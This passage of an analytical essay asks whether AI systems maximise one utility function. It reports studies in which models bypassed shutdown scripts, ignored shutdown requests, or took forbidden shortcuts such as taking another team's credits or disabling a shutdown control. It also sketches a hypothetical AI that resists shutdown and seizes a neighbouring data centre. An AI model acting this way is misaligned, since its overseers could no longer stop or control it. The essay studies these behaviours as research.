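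### Points, penalties and errors

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested whether models would give up something for an outcome that might matter to them. Eight models played a game in which they could pick 1, 2 or 3 and score that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, picking 2 earned free time. Each model saw each level 50 times.

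The researchers classed five of the 48 combinations of model and outcome as coherent trade-offs and 26 as no trade-off. Claude Opus 4.1 took the 3 points however severe the shutdown was, but gave them up as soon as the threat of deletion rose above zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them up only when the threat of deletion reached about the middle of the scale.

These numbers are weaker evidence against a utility function than they look. The models had instructions to maximise points, and a model whose utility depends only on points will always pick 3. Such a model has a stable utility function, yet the study counts it as showing no trade-off. The study also counted a trend as coherent only if the share of 3s moved in one direction across all 11 levels, so one stray answer in 50 could disqualify a clear trend. GPT-4o's response to losing capabilities shifted by 90 percentage points, but the study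 still called it "weak" because the change wasn't smooth. A random utility model predicts small fluctuations of this kind.

The abrupt differences between penalties are more informative, since they fit separate learned reactions to particular threats at least as well as one general wish to keep running. The researchers also tried announcing that the round was the last, which should remove any reason to avoid shutdown for the sake of later points. The results didn't match what a purely strategic player would do.

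In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) looked at mistakes instead of preferences. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 if its mistakes have no pattern.

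In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, variance made up a larger share of a model's errors the longer it reasoned or acted. This held even when longer and shorter attempts at the same question were compared. In larger Qwen3 models, the share was smaller on easy questions and about the same or larger on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

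The researchers infer that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This inference goes further than their measurements. Variance can make up a larger share of the error even as it shrinks. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.04, variance's share rises from 25% to 67%, but the model has become more reliable. Nearly all the tasks also had a known target, so the researchers measured how well models reached a goal set by someone else. They also warn that if developers train on a badly specified goal, the consistent part of the error could come to dominate as models improve.

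### Preferred outcomes that don't motivate

A fitted utility function matters for safety mainly if it guides what an AI does. *Utility Engineering* reports some evidence that it does. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Simple readouts of a network's internal activity also predicted its utilities, though a network can contain information that doesn't affect its choices.

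In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the forced-choice method on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic.

Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was on offer.

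| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| A prize the model ranks high instead of low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause as the prize, instead of none | 40.5% |

The first figure is no better than chance. An agent that maximised the fitted utilities and believed the offer would have worked harder for the better prize. Perhaps the models didn't believe the offer, but the harmful causes did affect their work, so they weren't ignoring the prize completely. A learned aversion that only certain topics activate would explain the pattern better than a general ranking of outcomes. A disposition to do equally good work for any acceptable cause, which many developers would want, would too. Forced choices can therefore measure a real and stable ranking that has little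 connection to how hard a model works.

### Ignoring a shutdown

For most of the predictions about power-seeking, a model's behaviour matters more than its stated preferences. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose study Thorstad reviews, had thirteen models solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the script and continued to further problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

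When the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when the prompt added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when the prompt stated that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) clarified the request further. They told three leading models that asking for the next problem was enough to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

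An AI with a strong preference for its own survival should resist more when it learns that shutdown is permanent. These models stopped resisting, which suggests that the earlier resistance came from the order to finish the problems. Several accounts still fit this result. The models may have a fixed utility function that rewards following instructions, and may have been unsure which instruction counted. Or they may have two influences, one for finishing tasks and one for obeying, with clearer wording giving more weight to the second. As Thorstad points out, the result also comes from a single harmless task, and most of the stubborn resistance came from one model.

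Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) covered far more situations in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a shutdown request into recordings of AI agents at work and asked a model to continue from there. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Across 63,000 tests, seven recent models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions.

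The researchers also ran a smaller test without signatures, and another in which they hid a fake shutdown request in a data file, where the right response is to keep working. On the command-line tasks, five of the models did as follows:

| Model | Ignored a real request, signature available | Ignored a real request, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
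| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

Much of the apparent resistance in the third column is probably doubt about who sent the request. A fixed utility function can easily explain this, since only the model's beliefs change.

The effect of wording is harder to interpret. In the developers' sessions, models ignored 2.7% of plain requests to stop now and 0.3% of messages that the task was cancelled. An AI that values useful work would make the same distinction, because nobody will use the results of a cancelled task. But models also ignored only 0.4% of requests that mentioned a human overseer and an emergency, although the plain requests carried the same authority and were just as clear. Kimi K3 treated a warning about its budget, which ended with an order to stop, as a reason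 to finish quickly. These cases look more like the result of competing influences than of a settled ranking, though the rates are low enough that most models had a disposition to stop on most tasks.

### Taking a shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, studied a wider range of the behaviour that instrumental convergence would predict. They gave ten models seven office-like computing jobs, such as keeping a service running on a tight budget. Each job had an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or disabling a shutdown control. The researchers varied one or two conditions at a time and checked the state of the computer afterwards.

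Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

| Change | Effect on the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Block the approved procedure | +15.7 |
| Permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Make the policy vague | +4.8 |
| Describe the job as critical | 0.0 |
| Make a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 |

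Models took the shortcut more often when it helped than when it didn't, so they were at least partly using it as a means to an end. Any account in which an AI plans towards a result predicts this pattern, including accounts based on a fixed utility function or on an influence that can plan. The pattern counts against the idea that the models were only imitating stories about rebellious AI. A closer review confirmed 83 cases, and in 74 of them the model tried the approved procedure first.

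The models may still weigh rules against results, despite the zero for critical jobs. The approved procedure was open in those runs, and models nearly always finished the job when it was open. Raising the stakes then makes both the approved route and the rule-breaking one more valuable, so it gives no extra reason to break a rule. The study did not combine high stakes with a blocked procedure, which would have been the informative test. In one job with the approved route blocked, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took them from another team. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished, as an AI that put rules first would.

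An AI might also act against its own stated judgement. For example, it might attack a stranger's software project during a task but, when asked separately, say that such an attack would be harmful.

A language model may call an act harmful when asked about it, yet do it during a task. Context-dependent influences would explain this if the model's concern about harm is active when someone asks about harm and weak in the middle of a task. A fixed utility function could also explain it, if the model knows the act is harmful but gives the harm little weight. In either case, a questionnaire would not reveal the danger.

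### Testing the simulation-running AI

Suppose the firm asks its AI a thousand times whether it would rather accept the midnight shutdown or carry on, and it answers "accept" 98% of the time. A Thurstonian model fitted to these answers would place the utility of accepting two units above that of carrying on. The firm still wouldn't know what the other 2% of answers mean, or whether the AI would show the same preference outside the questionnaire.

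The firm should first give the AI a way not to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "Equal" or "Depends" to moral dilemmas, which comes close to separating indifference from a gap in preferences. However, an AI that never reports a gap may just be bad at recognising one. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models almost never answered "can't decide" about someone else's preferences, even when the information given didn't rank the two bundles. The firm should therefore also sweeten the options, for example by offering one more finished simulation if the AI carries on, and see whether its answers change.

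Next, it could insert the shutdown order into recordings of the AI's actual job queue, and vary how many simulations remain and whether the AI can ask for an extension:

- If the AI resists more as the number of unfinished simulations grows, it is trading obedience against work, and a large enough job might tip it into a takeover.
- If it resists at the same low rate however much work is left, a strict priority or a disposition to stop fits better.
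- If it obeys in the chat window and resists in the queue with the same information, the context is driving the choice.

If the AI never resists in 300 independent tests, the firm can be 95% confident only that the true rate of resistance in such tests is below about 1%. That could still mean up to ten failures in a thousand nights. The tests also don't cover the passwords for the neighbouring data centre unless the firm includes an opportunity that the AI believes is real.

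## Whether these alternatives turn back into a single utility function

An AI might start with gaps in its preferences, or with influences that pull in different directions, and lose both as it becomes more capable. The usual reason for expecting this is the coherence argument, an early version of which Omohundro illustrated with his driver on the Memphis loop:

1. If an agent doesn't maximise expected utility, someone can lead it into a sure loss using only trades that it is willing to make.
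2. Highly capable agents avoid sure losses.
3. Highly capable agents will therefore behave as if they maximise expected utility.

An agent suffers a sure loss when, however events turn out, it ends up with something it likes less than what it could have had. A series of offers that causes a sure loss is called a money pump. If the argument works, the alternative models describe only weak or half-trained systems.

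### Two money pumps

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with an academic who has a contract as a full professor at $5,000. He prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But he also prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because it pays so much more. A dean charges him $20 for each swap. After three swaps he has his original contract back and is $60 poorer.

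An academic who looked ahead would avoid this, but Gustafsson shows that even he can lose money if the offers come in a different order. Suppose the dean first asks for $20 to leave the contract alone. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if he refuses again, the assistant post. The academic knows he would accept the assistant post at the last step, so he would take the associate post at the second, because he prefers it to the assistant post. He would rather pay $20 and stay a full professor than become an associate, so he pays, although refusing all three offers would have cost him nothing.

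The money pump against incomplete preferences works differently. You might prefer mint choc chip ice cream to plain mint, but have no preference between pistachio and either of them. If you have mint choc chip and someone offers you pistachio for it, you don't mind, so you swap. They then offer you plain mint for the pistachio, and you swap again. You now have plain mint instead of mint choc chip, without having made a swap you disliked.

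If you were indifferent between mint choc chip and pistachio, you would prefer pistachio to plain mint, so you would refuse the second swap. The gap makes the loss possible but not certain. The academic wants every trade he makes, whereas you could have turned down either swap without going against a preference.

### What the theorems leave out

Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem proves the first step of the coherence argument. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem links four axioms to expected utility and doesn't involve losses. Leonard Savage's later theorem is similar, except that it derives the agent's probabilities from the agent's preferences. Dutch book theorems concern sure losses, but only those from betting according to inconsistent probabilities. The complete class theorem, from statistics, concerns policies that can't be improved in one situation without doing worse in another,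 but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Critics replied that this dispute is partly about wording, since a suitable theorem exists once we assume completeness and transitivity. That is true, but an agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't satisfy completeness. The argument for completeness has to rest on money pumps, which depend on assumptions about how an agent makes a series of choices.

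Thornley suggested stopping the money pump with a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. If you have traded mint choc chip for pistachio, you may keep the pistachio but not swap it for plain mint. The policy never requires you to act against a preference, because you didn't prefer the mint to the pistachio.

You can also lose out by refusing a trade. Suppose you have plain mint and could swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for mint choc chip. You prefer mint choc chip to plain mint, but you don't prefer pistachio to plain mint. If you trade only for things you prefer, you never make the first swap, so you miss the mint choc chip. The policy therefore also has to take future trades into account, and rule out any series of trades when another available series ends in something you prefer.

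### Is it irrational to keep to a plan?

This policy is a form of resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan even when a later choice, considered alone, would allow you to depart from it. Gustafsson objects that you have no reason to refuse the plain mint at the second offer, because the mint choc chip is gone and nothing still available is better than plain mint. He relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. He adds that wanting to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the policy, because completing your preferences would avoid them too.

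Thornley answers that the issue is what advanced AI systems will do, not what rationality requires of them. Resolute choice looks quite ordinary in that setting, because developers often score an AI on a whole task, and an AI that takes account of what it has given up will tend to score better than one that doesn't. Resolute choice is also less demanding for an agent with gaps than for the academic, who would have to refuse the assistant post at the last step to keep his contract for free, even though he prefers the post.

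Gustafsson's other point still holds despite this reply. Planning ahead and completing one's preferences both prevent the loss, so we can't tell from the money pump which of them an AI will do.

### Would a capable AI bother?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences works for predicting an AI's behaviour. He still rejects the coherence argument, partly because nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 0.1% risk or any smaller one. That may be foolish, but it isn't a sure loss, because the penny always removes some risk. The argument therefore doesn't apply to an AI that ranks options lexicographically.

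Bales also doubts that capable agents avoid every sure loss. Suppose a company's board has three members, Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Majority voting then gives the board cyclic preferences, yet companies in ruthless markets still use it. To exploit such a cycle, someone has to know about it, want to profit from it and have the right things to trade. Such a person could often use lies or threats instead, which also work on expected-utility maximisers.

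Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that developers could spend on other improvements, such as making an AI better at understanding the stock market. An AI that designs its own successor might not want the successor to be consistent. If the original AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor has to lack one of these preferences. A successor that preferred A to C would pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI would regard as paying for something worse.

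Bales concludes only that the risk of exploitation pushes an AI towards behaving like a maximiser, mainly in situations that it meets often and where someone is likely to exploit it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also treats coherence as a force. This reading seems right, but it leaves open how strong the force is and what might oppose it.

### A committee that signs a contract

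The researcher John Wentworth has defended both sides. *Why Subagents?* (2019) considers an agent that keeps whichever of two pizza toppings it has. This agent can be described as a committee whose members each have a utility function and can veto any change. One member prefers pepperoni and vetoes a switch to mushroom, while the other prefers mushroom and vetoes a switch to pepperoni. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles, provided the number of options is finite. He gave the real example of financial markets, which are hard to exploit but have no single utility function, because their behavior depends on how wealth is distributed among traders.

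Nate Soares persuaded him that he had overlooked contracts. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) explained the mistake in *Why Not Subagents?*, where John and David share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

John and David receive a few random offers to swap their pizza for another, and they swap only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, yet both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom. They could agree in advance to drop both vetoes. They would then have a complete joint ranking of the pizzas, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

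But one concession may matter more often than the other. Suppose John's concession moves 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy, while David's moves 30 points from anchovy to pepperoni. David would lose from this trade, so they randomise the contract to bind him to his concession with a probability of only one in three.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average utility | John's average utility |
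|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 40% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Both always concede | 20% | 10% | 70% | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| John always concedes, David with probability 1/3 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 2.1 | 2.2 |

The randomised contract leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and moves 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, so both gain. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is possible whenever an agent prefers B to A and has a preference gap between C and each of them, as in the ice cream example. They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent with them can do better by its own standards if it commits to filling the gaps.

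The paper acknowledges two weaknesses. First, John and David look only one swap ahead when they trade, but think about the future when they sign the contract. That combination makes more sense if a designer or a training process sets the preferences beforehand than if the agent itself does. Second, John and David may fail to agree on a contract if they expect different offers.

### Petersen's planning rule

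In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen replied that the loss comes from how John and David trade, not from the gaps in their preferences. He proposed a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent first rules out any open plan that it ranks below another open plan. It may then pick any remaining plan that wasn't already worse than another remaining plan at an earlier stage.

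Suppose John and David have mushroom pizza and know that they can swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. Under Petersen's rule they may stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, but they won't keep the mushroom. They avoid the loss without a contract and still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

Petersen proved that an agent following the rule never carries out a plan when it preferred another available plan. This holds when the agent knows every future offer. It also holds when chance plays a part, given a suitable form of backward induction. Wentworth had objected that small decision trees model real environments poorly, but Petersen's results don't depend on the size of the tree. An agent that is unsure which offers will come can assign them probabilities, as an agent with a utility function also must.

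A more serious worry, which Petersen calls trammelling, is that an agent that keeps making such choices might end up acting as if its preferences were complete. He compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the water, we can predict where it will stop, but it still doesn't prefer water and might choose the hay next time.

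Trammelling does occur when options appear that the agent never considered. Suppose you swap mint choc chip for pistachio, thinking it is the only offer, and someone then offers you plain mint. Accepting would leave you worse off than when you started, so to avoid that loss you keep the pistachio and act as if you preferred it to mint. Petersen proved that this effect has a limit. If an agent can rank any two options in the same class but none in different classes, the best option in each class always remains unranked against the best in the others. For example, if an agent with Thornley's POST preferences, which rank only runs of equal length, can choose among 30 lengths, at least 30 options remain unranked against each other however many choices it makes.

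Wentworth still objected that, for shutdown, people care about what an AI does, not what it might equally well have done. If the AI starts by picking a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then sticks to it, it may work to stop people pressing the button. Petersen answered that his rule isn't meant to make an AI safe by itself. Thornley's proposal adds the condition that the AI won't give anything up to shift probability between run lengths, and the gaps in its preferences matter because they leave it with no reason to want such a shift. Petersen had not yet worked out formally how an agent that met all these conditions would behave.

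Petersen's results show that an AI can keep its gaps without suffering sure losses, but they don't show that it will want to. Thornley himself has pointed out this weakness. Agents generally have a reason to protect their preferences, but an agent with a gap between X and Y loses nothing by its own standards if it comes to prefer one to the other.

### When several scores become one

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups that we can apply to the dimensions of a vector-valued objective. It assumes that the preferences of the group and of each member satisfy the four axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two options when all its members are, and prefers one option to another when some members prefer it and none oppose it. The group must then rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with a positive weight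 for each.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that a group's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and doesn't show that they will. A committee whose members have vetoes, for example, respects unanimous preferences but can leave some options unranked against each other. A parent with one sweet and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the sweet to either child outright. No weighted sum of the children's utilities can rank the coin toss above both other options, because its score is the average of theirs.

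However, repeated choices can give an agent some reason to maximise a weighted sum. The ring road scores 7 for safety and 5 for speed, and the self-driving taxi would never take it if it maximised a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Over eight trips, taking the back roads five times and the motorway three times averages 7 for safety and 5.75 for speed. A taxi that cares only about averages should therefore give up the ring road, just as John and David should sign their contract. But a taxi that has to be reasonably safe on every trip should keep the ring road as an option, because the motorway scores only 2 for safety.

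A lexicographic order is more stable, because an agent can follow it consistently without combining its priorities into a single number. But training may produce only an imitation of it, such as a very large weight on obedience, which a big enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh.

### Influences that merge on reflection

Unlike most agents with gaps, an agent made of shards may give something up to undo its own choices. While the girl in the kitchen can't see the lollipop, she might give up a minute of her game to have someone shut the cupboard. When the door swings open, she might give up another minute to stop them from shutting it again. If this happened every day, she would lose two minutes of play a day and gain nothing. She would do better to decide how much lollipops matter to her and stick to it.

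In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo described another route to the same result. In what he calls value systematization, an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, much as physicists came to explain falling apples and orbiting planets by a single law of gravity. A person who cares about honesty, fairness and her friends might decide that all three matter because they make people's lives better, and then start to favour lies that make people's lives better. The simpler value rarely fits every old one, so she has to give up either some simplicity or some of what she used to care about.

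Soares made a related criticism of shard theory in 2022, in response to Turner's plan for training an AI to value diamonds. Soares expected an agent made of shards to resolve the conflicts among its shards as it reflected, and doubted that the values its developers intended would remain intact.

Defenders of shard theory can reply that reflection is done by the shards themselves. An agent judges a proposed change to its values using the shards that are active at the time, and shards that can plan have a reason to stop a merger that would weaken them. People also reflect for decades without ending up with one simple value, but this supports the reply less than it seems to, because people can't edit their own brains, and some future AI systems may be able to edit their own weights or train their successors.

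Even a complete merger need not produce a paperclip maximiser. The result could be a weighted sum that includes the values of every shard. Soares's worry applies most strongly to influences that are narrow or rarely active, such as restraint when there is a chance to seize power, because these may have little effect on the outcome.

### Training, reflection and competition

Three separate pressures could push an AI towards a single utility function, and they don't always push in the same direction.

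Training teaches an AI to avoid losses that lower its score, but only in situations that come up in training. It can also preserve gaps in preference that the coherence argument predicts will disappear. For example, DReST gives an agent more reward for varying the length of its runs, so an agent trained on it would lose reward if it came to favour one length. Larger language models give more coherent answers to forced choices, but this doesn't settle whether such gaps disappear, because the tests gave the models no way to report them.

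Reflection matters only once an AI can notice its own inconsistencies and do something about them. The AI also needs a reason to do so. The girl in the kitchen has one, but an agent that plans well despite gaps in its preferences may not.

Competition can push AIs toward a single utility function even if no AI ever reflects on its values. Customers may prefer an AI that will give something up to see a long project through, and a firm that sells neutral agents could lose business to one that doesn't. This pressure exists because caring about run length is useful, not because of money pumps, so Petersen's results don't remove it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that if other agents can partly observe an AI's utility function, the AI may gain by changing it, for example to make its promises or threats more believable. They think that AI systems in highly competitive settings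 might converge on nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing other agents. That function could be one that neither the developers nor the original AI would have chosen.

Each model needs different conditions to stay stable as capability grows:

| Model | What would have to hold |
|---|---|
| Incomplete preferences | The AI plans across its gaps, and either training keeps restoring them or the AI has some reason not to fill them |
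| Several scores with a threshold | The AI cares about each case separately, not only about the average |
| Lexicographic order | The top priority is a real priority and not just a large weight, and ties on it stay common enough for the AI to be useful |
| An AI uncertain about its goal | It keeps meeting questions that it can't answer as well without people |
| Randomly varying choices | Training rewards the variation, or at least doesn't penalise it |
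| Context-dependent influences | No influence can plan across contexts and rewrite the rest, or each can block changes that would weaken it |
| Dispositions of the whole policy | The AI doesn't come to treat its rules as means to a broader goal, and training still supports them where breaking them would pay |

The table leaves out an observer's uncertainty about an AI's goals, which isn't a feature of the AI.

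### The simulation-running AI after a merger

The firm's AI with two influences accepts the midnight shutdown when a staff member mentions it in the chat window, but takes over the neighbouring data centre when it reads the same order in its job queue. Suppose it gives up one simulation each evening to mute the chat window, and another the next morning to turn it back on. After ten days it has lost 20 simulations, and the chat window is back to its original setting. Merging the two influences would save those simulations.

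The merged AI's behavior depends on the weights it settles on. Accepting the shutdown scores 0 for finishing simulations and 10 for doing as the staff ask. Carrying on scores 4 and 0, and taking the extra computing scores 10 and −10.

| Weights the AI adopts | Accept | Carry on | Take the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| As active in the chat window (0.5 for finishing, 0.9 for the staff) | 9 | 2 | −4 |
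| As active in the job queue (1 for finishing, 0.2 for the staff) | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The AI may become safe in both contexts if it resolves the conflict while talking to the staff, or dangerous in both if it does so during a long night of simulations. The outcome depends on whether the staff's wishes get at least half as much weight as the simulations. The firm would therefore want to know when and where its AI reflects on its goals, as well as how it behaves beforehand.

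Suppose Thornley's neutral AI could give itself a preference for running all month. Its later self would then block the shutdown and finish one fewer simulation either way (9 instead of 10 if it stopped at midnight anyway, or 109 instead of 110 if it ran all month). The neutral AI prefers more simulations in each case, so it has a reason to reject the change. That reason would disappear if its later self could block the shutdown without losing any simulations.

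## How much value each model leaves in a future shaped by AI

The merged AI in the last example still gave some weight to what the staff wanted. If an AI like it came to control far more than one firm's machines, a small weight on human welfare might leave people a small but decent part of the future, or nothing.

### The fragility of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to treat advanced AI as a danger to humanity, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will hold almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality. His main example is a mind that shares nearly all human values but doesn't get bored, and so might replay one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind might feel that it was making discoveries and helping friends without doing either. Yudkowsky thought that several such omissions, though not all,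 would remove almost all of the future's value.

Part of this argument applies to any AI. Human values came from a particular evolutionary history, so other minds may not share them. But the claim that a small error would lose nearly all the value depends on the AI maximising a single function. Yudkowsky predicted that most expected-utility maximisers would explore for as long as it was useful, then repeat the best option they had found. Suppose an AI scores repeating one experience at 10 per unit of resources and a varied life at 9.9. If returns are constant, a maximiser puts all its resources into the repeated experience for a 1% advantage. An AI that divided its resources in proportion to the scores would put almost half of them into varied lives.

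Even for a maximiser, adding something to human values does less harm than leaving something out. *On the fragility of values* considers an AI that maximises W + U, where U is a complete statement of what people value and W is something else. If W can vary by at most one unit, the AI never gives up more than one unit of U for it. The essay concludes that values are fairly robust once they are fully specified and that defining them is the fragile step, but this is reassuring only when W is small.

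### Dividing everything

The share of resources that goes to things people value is a separate question from how much of the possible value that share secures. Suppose the simulation-running AI controls all the resources that anyone could ever reach. It gives running simulations a weight of 0.99 and human welfare a weight of 0.01, and it scores each aim by the share of resources that aim receives.

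| How the AI decides | What people get |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, constant returns | Nothing |
| Weighted product | 1% |
| One random draw, with the winning aim taking all | A 1% chance of everything |
| Lexicographic order, simulations first | Whatever the simulations can't use |
| A veto for each aim | What they already hold |
| Any unbeaten division | No prediction |
| Context-dependent influences | Depends on which are active at the time |

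If people get a share h, the weighted sum is 0.99 × (1 − h) + 0.01 × h. Moving resources to people lowers the first term by 99 times as much as it raises the second, so the AI moves none. People would get nothing even if their weight were 0.49. The weighted product is (1 − h)^0.99 × h^0.01, which is zero if people get nothing and highest when h is 0.01.

The harsh result for the weighted sum depends on each aim's score rising in proportion to its share of resources. If each score is instead the square root of that share, people get about 0.01% of all resources. If the human score reaches its maximum of 1 once people have a millionth of all resources, the AI gives them that millionth and keeps the rest, because this adds 0.01 to the weighted sum through the human aim and subtracts less than 0.000001 through the other.

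If the AI picks its aim by random draw, the result depends on how often it draws. A single draw gives people a 1% chance of getting the whole future, while a separate draw for each of a billion galaxies gives them very nearly 1% of the galaxies. If the weights instead describe the AI's own uncertainty about which aim is right, and it can't learn more, it averages the two aims and people again get nothing. If they describe an observer's ignorance about an AI with one fixed aim, people have a 1% chance of getting everything and no prospect of another draw.

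An AI that puts simulations first leaves something for people only if it reaches a point where more resources no longer help. It never reaches that point if it aims for as many simulations as possible. It might if it aims for only 100, although it could keep using resources to check its count. Slack would help people more reliably, because an AI that treats any result within 1% of the best as a tie can give them that 1%.

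A veto lets the AI's concern for people block any plan that makes them worse off than they are now. If people live around only one star, they would keep it, but the AI could take all the other stars because that wouldn't make people worse off. An AI that never took what belongs to someone else would leave people much the same share. If the AI may pick any unbeaten split, it may pick any split at all, because giving one aim more always gives the other less.

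Finally, suppose the weights are the strengths of two influences when both are fully active. The AI gives people everything if the simulation influence falls below about a hundredth of its full strength while the other influence stays fully active, as might happen during a conversation about someone's suffering. Otherwise it gives them nothing. If the AI makes many separate allocations and 3% of them happen in such conversations, people get about 3% of the resources, provided the AI doesn't take them back later.

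### Averaging by multiplication

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, defended multiplication as a reasonable way for an agent to balance conflicting goals. The agent works out the expected utility of an option for each goal, raises it to the power of that goal's weight, and multiplies the results:

score = E[U₁]^w₁ × E[U₂]^w₂ × …

*The Geometric Expectation* connects this rule to Nash bargaining, in which the parties choose the agreement with the highest product of their utilities.

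Multiplication has the advantage that the units don't matter. In the weighted sum, measuring human welfare in units a hundred times smaller raises its effective weight from 0.01 to 1, and the AI gives people everything. A 1% weight on people therefore has no definite meaning in a sum until someone fixes a common scale. In the product, the same change multiplies every option's score by the same amount, so people still get 1%. But the zero point does matter. If the AI measures human welfare from the 5% that people already hold, they get that 5% plus 1% of the remainder, or 5.95%.

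However, the rule does not guarantee people 1%, because it multiplies expected scores. With constant returns, a certain 1% and a 1% chance of everything both give people an expected score of 0.01 and the simulations 0.99, so the AI is indifferent between them.

Garrabrant discusses a similar problem in *Respecting your local preferences*. In the example, one third of you wants to play video games and two thirds wants to save the world. You could be in any of five kinds of world, and an hour's effort does five times as much good in the fifth as in the first. If the rule treats your wish to play as a single goal across all five, you play all the time in the two worlds where effort does least good and never in the other three. But the part of you that wants to play in this world doesn't care how much you would play in another. Garrabrant therefore splits the wish into five goals, one for each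 world, each with a fifteenth of the total weight. You then play 100% of the time in the first world, and 50%, 33%, 25% and 20% of the time in the second through fifth. An AI that cared about people locally in this way would not accept a future in which the people who actually exist got nothing.

An agent that multiplies utilities breaks the independence axiom. In *Geometric rationality is not VNM rational*, Alice wants to move to Atlanta, and Bob wants even more to move to Boston. If those were the only options, they would choose Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job in California, which he would much prefer to either city, so they agree to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get it. He doesn't get the job, and someone offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny. They refuse and keep to their plan because it was fair when they made it.

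Critics reply that this describes a procedure for settling disputes, not a set of preferences. That matters little for forecasting, since an AI could follow such a procedure anyway. A bigger limitation is that Garrabrant argues for the rule as a sensible way to behave, which is no evidence that training produces it. *Unpacking geometric rationality* (2025) rebuilds the idea in smaller steps, but it too describes a possible agent.

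### What 1% is worth

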